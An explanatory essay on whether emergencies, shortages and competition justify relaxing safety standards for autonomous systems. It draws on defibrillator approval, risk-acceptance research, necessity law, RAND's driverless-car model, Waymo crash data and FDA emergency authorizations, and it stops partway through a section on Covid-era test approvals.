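# How Emergencies and Shortages Change the Safety Standards for Autonomous Systems

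## What a safety standard consists of and what can press on it

A safety standard for an autonomous system is the set of conditions the system must meet before anyone may use it. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, such as a driverless taxi or a drone that steers itself onto a target. Regulators, armies and hospitals mostly write their standards when there is no emergency or shortage, and waiting another year for more testing does little harm. During a war, an epidemic or a labor shortage, the same delay can do much more harm, so people use machines that they would otherwise have sent back for more work. Sometimes this is clearly the right choice. To judge it, one has to know which part of the standard changed and what the machine replaced.

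### The four parts, on one device

A required standard covers performance (how well the system must do its job), evidence (how strong the proof of that performance must be), human supervision (how closely a person must watch and what that person can stop) and liability (who pays for harm). Each can be raised or lowered separately, though people tend to talk about "lowering the standard" as if it were a single requirement.

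The automated external defibrillator, the box on the wall of an airport or a gym, is one of the simplest autonomous systems. A bystander sticks two pads on the chest of someone who has collapsed, and the device reads the heart's rhythm and determines whether to give an electric shock. A shock can restore a working rhythm in ventricular fibrillation, where the heart muscle quivers instead of pumping, and in some cases of ventricular tachycardia, where the heart beats dangerously fast. A shock may harm a heart that is beating normally.

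Two numbers measure the device's performance. Sensitivity is the share of shockable rhythms that it recognises, and specificity is the share of other rhythms that it correctly does not shock. Innolitics' *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator*, a third-party summary of a file at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists the targets for one model: sensitivity above 90% for coarse ventricular fibrillation and above 75% for tachycardia, and specificity above 99% for a normal rhythm. That model scored 98.7%, 78% and 100% respectively. A regulator could cut the 90% target to 80% without changing the trials that makers run, the instructions that bystanders follow or the lawsuits that courts hear.

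The FDA has tightened the evidence it requires for automated external defibrillators. Until 2015, makers could use the 510(k) route, under which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA then required premarket approval, for which a company must show directly that its own product is safe and effective, because the devices had a poor safety record. The order, *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (2015), also covers the accessories that a defibrillator needs to read a heart rhythm. *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016), an article from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, reports that the FDA received about 72,000 adverse event reports between January 2005 and September 2014, and that manufacturers began more than 100 recalls. Reversing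 the 2015 change would relax only the evidence requirement. The device would still have to recognise fibrillation nine times in ten, but the maker would have to prove less before selling it.

Defibrillators already on sale differ in how much human supervision they require. A semi-automatic model decides whether to give a shock and a person presses the button, while a fully automatic one gives a warning and delivers the shock itself. Both can use the same algorithm. US law shields most bystanders who use a defibrillator in good faith from liability, and legislators could extend that shield to the manufacturer. The device would be no less accurate, but someone hurt by a wrongful shock would have nobody to sue.

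### Why "95% reliable" means nothing by itself

Reliability is the share of uses in which a system does what it should in real conditions. The 98.7% above covers only how well the algorithm reads one kind of rhythm, but a flat battery or a pad that will not stick to a wet chest is also a failure. The 72,000 reports do not give a failure rate either, because they come without a count of total uses.

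Even when we know that a defibrillator is 95% reliable, whether that is good depends on the baseline, meaning what would happen without the device. On a ferry with no doctor and no other defibrillator, a passenger whose heart is fibrillating will almost certainly die. A device that works 95 times in 100 is then a huge gain, and its five failures leave those passengers roughly where they would have been without it. But in a cardiac ward where staff get it right 99 times in 100 with their own equipment, using the same device in place of their equipment causes four extra failures in every hundred uses.

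The severity of a failure matters just as much. A robot vacuum cleaner that misses 5% of the floor is still good enough to use, but an automatic landing system that botched 5% of landings would never carry passengers. A single device can also fail in ways that differ in severity, which is one plausible reason why the Philips targets tolerate missing nearly 10% of fibrillations but shocking under 1% of healthy rhythms. A missed fibrillation leaves the patient as badly off as with no device, while a shock to a healthy rhythm does harm that the device itself causes.

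That imbalance can go too far. *Risk Within Reason* criticises society's management of risks to life for, among other faults, giving too much weight to risks of commission relative to risks of omission. Unrecognised fibrillation can kill a patient just as a bad shock can. Deaths of that sort are missing from the baseline, because nobody files an adverse event report when no machine was present. Weighing the two kinds of loss against each other requires a calculation of expected harm, which uses the baseline as an input.

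### Four kinds of pressure

People who want a standard relaxed usually appeal to necessity, arguing that inaction will cause serious harm and that no adequate alternative is available in time. They make this argument in quite different situations.

An acute emergency is a sudden need that people expect to end. In March 2020, with Covid-19 filling intensive care units, the FDA allowed American hospitals to use ventilators that it had not approved. War is like an acute emergency, except that an enemy is trying to make things worse. Ukrainian units have flown drones that guide themselves over the last stretch to the target, because Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. A chronic shortage is a lack of workers or services with no expected end. Japan has too few carers for its old people, and its government has spent years subsidising robots and sensors for nursing homes.

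Competitive pressure is the fear that a rival who deploys first will gain a damaging advantage. When airlines began ordering Airbus's more efficient A320neo, Boeing responded by updating its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The updated 737 had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of the updated aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

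| Pressure | How long it lasts | Who declares it | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute emergency | Weeks to a few years | A public authority, usually by a formal act that it can revoke | Mostly the people who would otherwise go without |
| War | Unknown, but people expect an end | A government, or the enemy by attacking | Soldiers, and civilians who had no say |
| Chronic shortage | Decades | Nobody in particular; it shows up in vacancies and waiting lists | The people whom the service is short of staff to serve |
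| Competitive pressure | As long as the rival keeps up | The competitor, about itself | Customers and bystanders, while the gain goes to the competitor |

The differences in the middle column are important. An official who declares an emergency can also declare it over, and lawyers can argue about whether the declaration was justified. No official can end a shortage by declaring it over. Under competitive pressure, the party that claims to need an exception also profits from it, which is a good reason to trust the claim less.

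The last column is relevant to how careful people will be. *Risk Within Reason* warns of extravagant spending on safety when the people who bear a risk do not share the cost of reducing it. Conversely, there will probably be too little safety when a company or ministry saves money by relaxing a standard and somebody else gets hurt if the machine fails. The unapproved ventilator is the easiest of the four cases in this respect, because the patient who bears the risk also needs the air.

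### Starr and Fischhoff on acceptable risk

Research on the idea that people tolerate more risk when their need is greater goes back to the American engineer Chauncey Starr, who in 1969 tried to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" from behaviour alone. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, his method, revealed preference, assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If so, accident statistics show what level of risk people find acceptable.

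Starr compared miners' accident rates with their wages, and plotted the risk of death from several common activities against a dollar estimate of their benefits. He drew three conclusions. At the same level of benefit, people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as food preservatives. The risk they accept rises with about the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. And they seem to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for how much other risk to tolerate.

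These well-known numbers are sensitive to how the data are analyzed. Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences*. They subtracted about $2.00 an hour from miners' wages, as the part that pays for ordinary work and that people in safe jobs also earn, and the cubic relationship became nearly linear. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no benefit figure, so its position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Without it, the other three points gave roughly a sixth power. The two refitted curves also cross, so no fixed ratio such as 1,000 to 1 separates them.

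The benefit figures were just as unreliable. Starr put the benefit of electric power at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen found that the sector's own output came to about $100 per person at most. They still thought it likely that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk play an important part in whether people accept the risk, and that part of Starr's result is worth keeping even though his exponents are not.

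Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues replied in 1978 with a method called expressed preference, which involves asking people what they think. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group, and included members' husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study and describe the procedure in detail in *What makes risk acceptable* (2016). Some participants judged the benefit to society of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, and others judged the risk of dying from each. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scaled the rest from there. Then everyone said whether each item's present risk was acceptable, or how many times safer it ought to be, or how many times riskier it could be. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gives the acceptable risk. In the repeat study, motor vehicles had a perceived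 risk of 50 and participants wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 6.3.

In the 1978 survey, half of all judgments were that the activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was acceptable, and 10% that its risk could be higher. This counts against Starr's premise, since people who thought society had already found the right balance would not have asked for so much more safety. The survey partly supported him on benefits. Perceived benefit had little to do with an activity's current risk, but it did correlate with the level of risk people considered acceptable, at 0.42 among those who judged risks first and 0.31 among those who judged benefits first. Benefit therefore accounted for roughly a tenth to a sixth of the variation in acceptable risk. Besides voluntariness, Slovic and colleagues list familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, equity and level of knowledge as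 influences on what people accept.

In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber put the same questions to 75 Americans recruited online and did not find even the modest link between benefit and acceptable risk. The correlations were −0.12 and −0.19, neither distinguishable from zero. The ranking of the 30 items by risk and by benefit had barely changed in 35 years, but only 26% of judgments now favoured more safety. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, yet participants on average wanted almost no change in it. The samples were small and of different kinds, so this does not refute the 1978 result. But the evidence that people accept more risk from what they need is weaker than the claim's frequent repetition suggests.

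Starr and Fischhoff both compared different activities at a given level of need. Neither studied what happens to a single activity when the need for it jumps, as it does in an emergency, though some later surveys on autonomous weapons come closer to testing this. An emergency also moves Starr's two factors in opposite directions. It makes the machine more beneficial but takes away the choice, since someone unconscious on the floor of a ferry, for example, has not volunteered for the risk.

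### A worse baseline or a changed rule

In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff calls the acceptable level of risk perhaps the most widely sought quantity in the management of hazardous technologies, a threshold below which a technology can proceed without further worry. A fixed threshold does not account for the alternative to using the technology. Some other rules do, such as one that permits using a device if the patient will probably do better with it than without it.

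Under a comparative rule, a device passes if it does better than the care otherwise available. A defibrillator that works 80% of the time would fail in a cardiac ward, where the staff do better, but pass on a ferry, where the alternative is worse. If an epidemic left the ward so short of staff that patients waited ten minutes for trained help, the device would pass there too, because the baseline would be worse even though the rule was the same. Once the staff returned, the device would fail again and have to be removed from the ward.

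Suppose instead that the authority lowers the required sensitivity from 90% to 80%, or waives the trials. The rule itself has then changed, and it does not change back when the staff return. The device stays in use until somebody decides to restore the old requirement.

In practice, the text of a standard doesn't always show whether the rule has changed. Whoever wrote "90%" presumably had some baseline in mind, so cutting the number when that baseline collapses can serve its original purpose. An official can also leave the text alone but choose a baseline that makes the system look better, such as by comparing a care robot with no care at all when the real alternative was an overworked nurse. A useful test is whether the authority would refuse the same system, on the same evidence, once the old alternative returned. If so, the rule has held.

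The test works best for performance and worst for liability. A shortage of nurses can make an 80% device worth having, but it is not a reason for a patient injured by the device to bear the cost. A manufacturer may answer that it will not supply the device without protection from lawsuits. Sometimes that will be true, but the argument is then about the manufacturer's terms and no longer about the patient's alternatives.

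## When an unreliable system is better than waiting

Comparing a machine with the care that people would otherwise get can justify using a machine that no hospital would buy in normal times. But the comparison leaves some questions open, such as who gets hurt when the machine fails and whether anyone will remove it later. A complete argument from necessity has five premises:

1. Serious harm is already happening or will happen soon.
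2. No adequate alternative will arrive in time.
3. The system lowers expected harm compared with what would really happen without it.
4. The new risk falls fairly on the people who bear it.
5. The exception ends when the need ends.

The argument needs all five, and there are good reasons to doubt each. Lawyers and philosophers worked through several of these doubts in cases about shipwrecks and bombing raids, long before anyone built an autonomous system.

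### Urgent harm and self-made emergencies

Criminal law sometimes accepts that breaking a rule was right, as when a hiker breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard. The best-known version of this defence is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for states to copy. The encyclopedia entry *Justification* gives its text. An act that someone believes necessary to avoid a harm is justifiable if that harm is greater than the one the law aims to prevent, no other law already provides for the situation, and the legislature has not plainly ruled the defence out. The person only has to believe that the act is necessary, but a judge or jury decides which harm was greater.

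The Code does not require the harm to be imminent. Some states that adapted it added that requirement. Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils* uses the word "imminent", and the Maine Revised Statutes limit the defence to "imminent physical harm". Without such a limit, almost any policy goal can count as an emergency. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year, including more than 37,000 in 2016, so a carmaker could plead necessity for a half-tested driverless car at any time.

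Slow harm still matters, though. An old woman with nobody to help her eat will lose weight over months, even if no single day is an emergency. Timing matters mainly because more time may allow a better solution. If the harm is two years away, there is time to train a carer or finish a trial. Decision-makers also can't wait until disaster is certain. Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Commentary on §703-302* quotes the view that a high probability of disaster has to be enough, since otherwise the defence could never succeed.

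A lack of alternatives is often somebody's fault, which is a good reason to distrust a plea of necessity. A hospital group may have no nurses tonight because it froze their pay for ten years. Under the Code's second paragraph, a person who recklessly or negligently brought about the choice of evils cannot use the defence against a charge for which recklessness or negligence is enough. Suppose a camper carelessly lets a fire spread, then burns a neighbour's shed to make a firebreak that saves a village. A court could not convict him of destroying the shed on purpose, but it could still convict him of an offence that requires only carelessness.

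The same split between permission and responsibility works well for machines. A hospital that is short of nurses because it underpays them may still use the machine, because refusing it would make tonight's patients suffer for the hospital's pay policy. But the hospital remains answerable for the shortage and for what the machine does, since otherwise it could qualify for automation by underpaying nurses.

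Hoffheimer documents in *Codifying Necessity* that the US federal government and most states have refused to enact a general necessity defence in any form, and that the states that have one restrict it heavily. A legislature can instead write a narrow exception in advance, as Congress did with the emergency use authorization. Under it, the FDA weighs a product's likely benefits against its risks and checks for approved alternatives.

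### Filling a gap and replacing a workforce

The premise about expected harm implies that we should deploy the system if expected harm is lower with it than without it. Suppose a hospital has to assess 100 emergency patients a night but has enough doctors for only 60. Harm comes to 2% of patients assessed by doctors, 5% of those assessed by a machine, and 20% of those whom nobody assesses.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Patients harmed |
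|---|---|---|
| Doctors see 60, nobody sees 40 | 60 × 2% + 40 × 20% | 9.2 |
| Doctors see 60, the machine sees 40 | 60 × 2% + 40 × 5% | 3.2 |
| The machine sees all 100 | 100 × 5% | 5.0 |

A machine that is two and a half times as harmful as a doctor cuts total harm by about two thirds when it takes the 40 patients whom nobody would otherwise have seen. Giving it the 60 patients whom doctors would have seen raises total harm from 3.2 to 5. The shortage therefore justifies using the machine only for patients whom the available doctors can't see.

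The rule is easy to misapply when all the patients are counted together. A manager who compares the old hospital with a fully automated one will find that harm fell from 9.2 to 5 patients per 100, and will conclude that full automation passes. Full automation does beat having no machine whenever doctors can cover fewer than about 83 of the 100 patients. But the entire gain here comes from the 40 patients who were neglected before. Applying the rule to each group separately avoids the mistake, because it shows that the machine lowers the harm rate from 20% to 5% for those 40 but raises it from 2% to 5% for the other 60. If the hospital automates everything anyway, perhaps because the machine is cheaper, it has to justify replacing the doctors on financial grounds, since the shortage doesn't justify it.

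Real doctors may also respond to a shortage by rushing. If the same doctors hurried through all 100 patients and harmed 6% of them, the machine would do better than a rushed doctor. Giving 40 of the patients to the machine would still be the best option, with 3.2 patients harmed, provided the doctors then stopped rushing.

A more serious difficulty is that using the machine can change the figures in the table, because the hospital has less reason to recruit once the gap is covered. With enough doctors for everyone, 2 patients a night would be harmed, so for as long as the stopgap delays hiring, 1.2 more patients are harmed each night. This is no reason to avoid using the machine tonight, but next year's comparison should include the doctors the hospital could have hired by then.

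### Who bears the risk, and for how long

A choice that reduces the total number of deaths can still wrong particular people. In 1884 the English sailors Dudley and Stephens, adrift in a lifeboat after a shipwreck, killed the weakened cabin boy, and they and a third man survived by eating him. Dudley and Stephens could claim that one death had saved three lives, but the court convicted both of murder. Lyons (2013) says the judgment states the traditional view that nobody may take innocent lives even in such circumstances, and names the Model Penal Code as the most notable modern challenge to that view.

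Most uses of an unreliable machine are unlike the lifeboat case. In the example, the machine lowers the risk for each of the 40 patients from 20% to 5% without raising anyone else's. If the machine replaces the doctors, however, the risk for 60 patients rises from 2% to 5%, which is the kind of trade that the fairness premise rules out. Fairness also matters when the total stays at 3.2. If doctors always treat the rich district and the machine always treats the poor one, patients in the rich district face a 2% risk and those in the poor district face 5%. Assigning patients by lot gives everyone a 3.2% risk.

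An unreliable system is harder to justify when it endangers bystanders. A driverless car may kill a pedestrian who never asked for one. The usual reply is that the car replaces a human driver who might also have hit the pedestrian. This argument works if the car is safer for pedestrians and not just for its passengers. It often doesn't apply to civilians near a self-guided weapon.

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer set a much higher bar for harming people who gain nothing than the Code's balancing of evils does. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he borrowed Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for a danger that is both close and of an extreme kind, such as conquest by a regime that massacres and enslaves. He argued that a government may deliberately attack innocent people only in such an emergency, and that its leaders would still be guilty of something. Saving more lives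 than the attack takes is not enough. An army that fields a poorly tested drone is usually not aiming at civilians, so Walzer's test does not apply directly, but his reasoning suggests that the army needs more than a net saving of lives to justify putting uninvolved people at greater risk.

Walzer's main example also shows how an exception can continue after the reason for it has ended. He thought bombing German cities might have been defensible while Britain was fighting almost alone and its bombers were the only weapon that could reach Germany. By 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and the danger had receded, but most of the civilian deaths came later.

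A chronic shortage raises the opposite problem. It may never end, in which case the last premise can never be true. The sensible response is to stop calling the arrangement an exception. A country that expects to be short of carers for 40 years has time to demand full trials and set a permanent standard. Necessity justifies using the system until the trials finish.

### Deploying before anyone knows the harm rate

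So far the machine's harm rate has been known. In an emergency it rarely is, because people skip the trials that would measure it. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 5 or 30 per 100 uses. For patients whom nobody would otherwise see, using the machine causes an average of 17.5 harms per 100, compared with 20 for waiting. Using it also reveals the true rate. The hospital then keeps the machine if the rate is 5, or withdraws it if the rate is 30, which returns harm to 20. From then on, the average across the two cases is 12.5 harms per 100.

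When harm is this common, a hospital can quickly find out whether the machine is good or bad. If it withdraws the machine after six or more of the first 40 patients are harmed, it will withdraw a bad machine about 99 times in 100 and a good one once or twice in 100. A bad machine will harm about 12 of those 40 patients, 4 more than would be harmed if they were left alone.

The average falls to 12.5 only if staff notice the harms and can withdraw the machine. Otherwise it stays at 17.5, which is still slightly better than waiting with the numbers in this example. If the bad rate were 40 instead of 30, using the machine without both safeguards would lead to an average of 22.5 harms per 100 patients, which is worse than waiting. With both safeguards, there would be an average of 2.5 more harms than with waiting over the first hundred patients, then 7.5 fewer in every hundred after that. When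 the bad rate is above 35, the argument for early use therefore depends entirely on staff noticing failures and being able to withdraw the system.

Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose a rule of this kind in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. It would let a company launch with less certainty about safety than traditional methods demand, in exchange for stricter requirements on monitoring its cars afterwards. The company would still have to meet the four-part standard's evidence requirement, but after the launch instead of before it.

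A hospital can also learn by waiting if someone runs a small trial in the meantime. Suppose that to use the machine with a rate of 5 or 30, the hospital would dismiss its on-call staff and sign a long contract, so that it could not go back. Over 200 patients, permanent deployment leads to an expected 17.5 + 17.5 = 35 harms. If a trial elsewhere finds the true rate while the first 100 patients wait, the expected total is 20 harms during the wait and 12.5 afterward, or 32.5, and waiting prevents another 5 with each further hundred patients. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value, and Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch advanced AI includes a similar tradeoff between the harm from delay and what one learns from it. A pilot on a few dozen patients, with the old arrangements still in place, would usually be better than either plan.

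#### What makes failures hard to see

The people who know most about a machine's failures often stand to lose by reporting them. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) recounts how a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another collision had thrown into its path. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later reached a consent order with Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash.

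Even honest crash reports can be hard to use. American companies have to report their driverless cars' crashes but not their mileage. Only Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes its driverless mileage, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute's researchers counted 50 Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024 that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, but without Cruise's mileage, outsiders can't tell whether that is a lot. To identify such crashes, the researchers had to reduce 1,692 overlapping records to 977 incidents and read the descriptions one by one, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

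Correlated failure makes early experience misleading. If 100 machines each fail independently on 5% of nights, about five fail on a typical night, and the on-call doctors can step in. If a shared fault makes all 100 fail together on one night in 20, the average is the same, but the doctors can't cover for them all. With the shared fault, the hospital also has an almost even chance of seeing no failures in the first two weeks, which would make the machines seem more reliable than they are.

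In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they can ask remote staff to confirm what to do. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo could not keep up with the surge in requests, and stalled cars blocked traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could obstruct the response to an earthquake or a fire. A measure such as crashes per mile would miss this problem, because a stalled car can block traffic without crashing.

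Withdrawing a machine prevents further harm but does not undo the harm it has already done. The arithmetic above includes that harm for ordinary errors, but being unable to undo it matters much more when a single failure can be enormous. Suppose that the good machine, with its 5 harms per 100 uses, also has a 1% chance per 100 uses of a disaster that harms 2,000 people, such as a faulty update that changes doses across a national network. The disaster adds 20 to the expected harm per 100 uses, for a total of 25, which makes the machine worse than no service at all. Yet it has a 60% chance of getting through its first 5,000 uses without the disaster, so anyone watching it would probably see a steady 5 harms per 100 uses and decide to expand. For risks like this, someone has to find the fault beforehand through analysis and testing, or limit how much a single failure can affect.

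### RAND's model of early driverless cars

The best-known attempt to quantify the harm of waiting comes from RAND, an American policy research institute. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model that estimates future annual road deaths with and without driverless cars. The estimates depend on the user's assumptions about how much traffic grows, how quickly people adopt driverless cars, how safe those cars are at first, how fast they improve, whether owners can upgrade old ones, and how safe ordinary cars become.

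Kalra and Groves compared three policies, which would let consumers buy driverless cars once the cars were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average American driver. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their finding that in the short term the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions, and in the long term it did so under every combination of conditions they explored.

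RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates this with two of the 500 futures in the analysis. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, in 2040. People then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

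Most of the extra half million lives saved with early sales must come from adoption starting 20 years earlier, so that many people already own a driverless car by the time the cars are very good. Kalra and Groves stress that wide use also makes the cars safer sooner, because they learn from miles driven. But this learning explains only a small part of the difference between these two futures, since the cars become nearly perfect by 2035 with early sales and by 2040 without them.

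Kalra called waiting for flawless self-driving cars a clear case of the perfect being the enemy of the good. Legal Planet's *Perfection* (2019) objects to using that saying in public policy, partly because the good is sometimes not good enough. Here, "good" means 10% better than a human average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober and careful person could be safer driving an ordinary car. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that allowing even cars slightly worse than human drivers might save more lives in the end, if developers used the experience to improve them quickly. People on the road in the first years would then take an extra risk, without having been asked, for the benefit of people on the road later.

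RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said that he and his employers had no influence on the work. Anyone can inspect the model's inputs, so it is more useful to check them against what has happened since.

#### What the crash data of 2025 and 2026 show

Only Waymo has a record long enough to test much. Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (about 3 instead of about 58). An independent study by Teoh and colleagues, which used Waymo's mileage but judged the crashes separately, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in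 San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

Waymo's cars far exceed the 10% improvement over human drivers that RAND's early policy required, and they reached that level without wide use. Kalra and Groves had written that few lives might be lost by waiting if the technology improved rapidly without widespread deployment, but they thought this implausible. Waymo's project began in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was already 80% below the human benchmark after 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo reported 82% after about 170 million miles, and the figure is unchanged after 271.3 million.

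The injury data show little sign that more driverless miles made each mile much safer. However, the figures are cumulative, which hides recent changes, and Waymo was moving into new cities at the same time. Keeping the injury rate steady under those harder conditions may have taken a good deal of learning. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, the yearly rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so chance could produce a drop of that size. On this evidence, RAND's argument from learning looks weaker than it did in 2017. The argument from time holds up better, because each year that good cars stay off the road, people are injured in crashes those cars would have prevented. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

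It would also be very hard to tell when a car had met a 10% threshold. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* calculates that proving a car's safety in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Distinguishing a 10% improvement from chance takes roughly as many miles as human drivers would be expected to cover in nearly 400 crashes, or nearly 400 deaths if deaths are the measure. That is about 95 million miles for police-reported crashes, at the human rate in the insurance institute's study, and about 30 billion for deaths, which occur a little more than once per 100 million miles. An 80% improvement shows up much sooner, which is why Waymo can demonstrate its advantage in injuries. It can't yet do the same for deaths, and CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) argues against treating the existing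 record like a clinical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment clearly works.

The model leaves out public anger. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and concluded that the right moment to launch was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The Cruise crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian both helped to end programmes. The industry continued, and Waymo's driverless mileage rose from about half a million in 2022 to 40 million in 2024. Smaller incidents still provoke opposition. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that after Waymo cars hit animals in San Francisco, a member of the city's governing board urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate there.

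Waymo can send new software to its whole fleet, but its trouble with school buses suggests that this does not make mistakes easy to reverse. Its cars had driven past stopped buses with flashing red lights, and Waymo stated that corrective software was fully in place by 17 November 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, although Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Every software update also potentially invalidates previous experience, as Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, so the 271.3 million miles may be weaker evidence about the version on the road today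 than the total suggests.

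## Emergency authorization in medicine: accepting weaker evidence

The emergency use authorization (EUA) is a standing legal procedure in the United States that allows medical products to be used before testing is complete. During Covid-19 the FDA granted EUAs to more than 600 medical devices, by its own count over ten times as many as in all earlier emergencies combined. Most were products such as masks, ventilators and test kits, which are not autonomous. But officials had to decide each time how much evidence they could do without, and the results of several of those decisions were visible within a year.

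### How an authorization begins and ends

Congress created the emergency authorization power after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. Officials wanted to use drugs and vaccines against weapons such as anthrax, but researchers cannot test these products in the usual way without exposing volunteers to the weapon. The first version, from 2003, covered military emergencies. A 2004 law added domestic and public health emergencies, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Emergency use of medical products*.

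The procedure, which the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) sets out, starts outside the FDA. Usually the secretary of homeland security, defense or health first determines that there is an emergency, or a significant potential for one, involving a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent. The health secretary then declares that the situation justifies emergency authorizations. For Covid-19 this happened on 4 February 2020 for tests and on 24 March for medical devices in general. From then on the FDA could authorize a product if it concluded that:

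1. the agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease;
2. it is reasonable to believe, on all the available scientific evidence, that the product "may be effective" against that disease;
3. the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks;
4. there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The second criterion departs furthest from normal practice. In ordinary device review, the FDA looks for reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and the maker of a new drug must normally supply controlled trials. For an EUA, the agency will consider animal experiments and case reports, and for some devices it may accept laboratory tests alone. The fourth criterion makes the baseline part of the legal test, and an approved product that is too scarce to meet the need counts as unavailable.

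The FDA attaches conditions to an emergency authorization. The maker of an unapproved product must normally report adverse events and keep records that the FDA can inspect. Doctors receive a fact sheet on what is and isn't known about the product, and patients are supposed to learn that they can refuse it, although the usual informed consent rules don't apply. The FDA can also limit who uses the product and on whom, or waive manufacturing rules.

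An authorization lasts until the declaration behind it ends, unless the FDA revokes it sooner because the product no longer meets the criteria or has turned out to be unsafe. If it lasts more than a year, the FDA must tell the maker in writing what is preventing approval. The FDA can revoke an authorization quickly, as it did with the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, which it authorized for Covid-19 on 28 March 2020 and revoked on 15 June after a large British trial found no benefit. *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations*, by Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, reports that some authorized products were essential to the response, while others were pulled from the market as unsafe or ineffective.

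On paper, then, the rule stays the same in an emergency and only the baseline gets worse. A product fails the fourth criterion once an adequate approved alternative is available again. The weak point is that the FDA may then revoke the authorization but doesn't have to.

### The liability shield

Protection from lawsuits comes from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act), not from the EUA itself. The act lets the health secretary issue a separate declaration giving immunity from injury claims to the people and companies that develop, make, test, distribute or use a product against the emergency. The only exception is willful misconduct, so a patient injured by a manufacturer's carelessness cannot sue but can apply to a federal compensation fund.

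Congress granted the immunity to get companies to take part, not because the evidence was weak, since it also covers products with full approval. It gives companies a reason to accept review, because authorization is one way for an unapproved product to qualify. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a study by the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that few commercial makers of diagnostic tests took up an offer to start selling before they had applied. The inspectors could not establish why, but they noted that authorized tests qualified for PREP Act protection, and one company told them that insurers would not pay for its test without an authorization.

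### Seven weeks of unreviewed antibody tests

The FDA made that offer because the normal emergency procedure had just gone badly. On 4 February 2020, after a one-day review, it authorized a diagnostic test, which detects the virus itself, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Within a week, public health laboratories reported that part of the test didn't work, and an FDA official later traced the fault to contamination during manufacturing. By 21 February only seven of these laboratories were using the test, and the FDA authorized no other test until 29 February. With the epidemic spreading, requiring review first was starting to look more dangerous than letting laboratories use tests before review.

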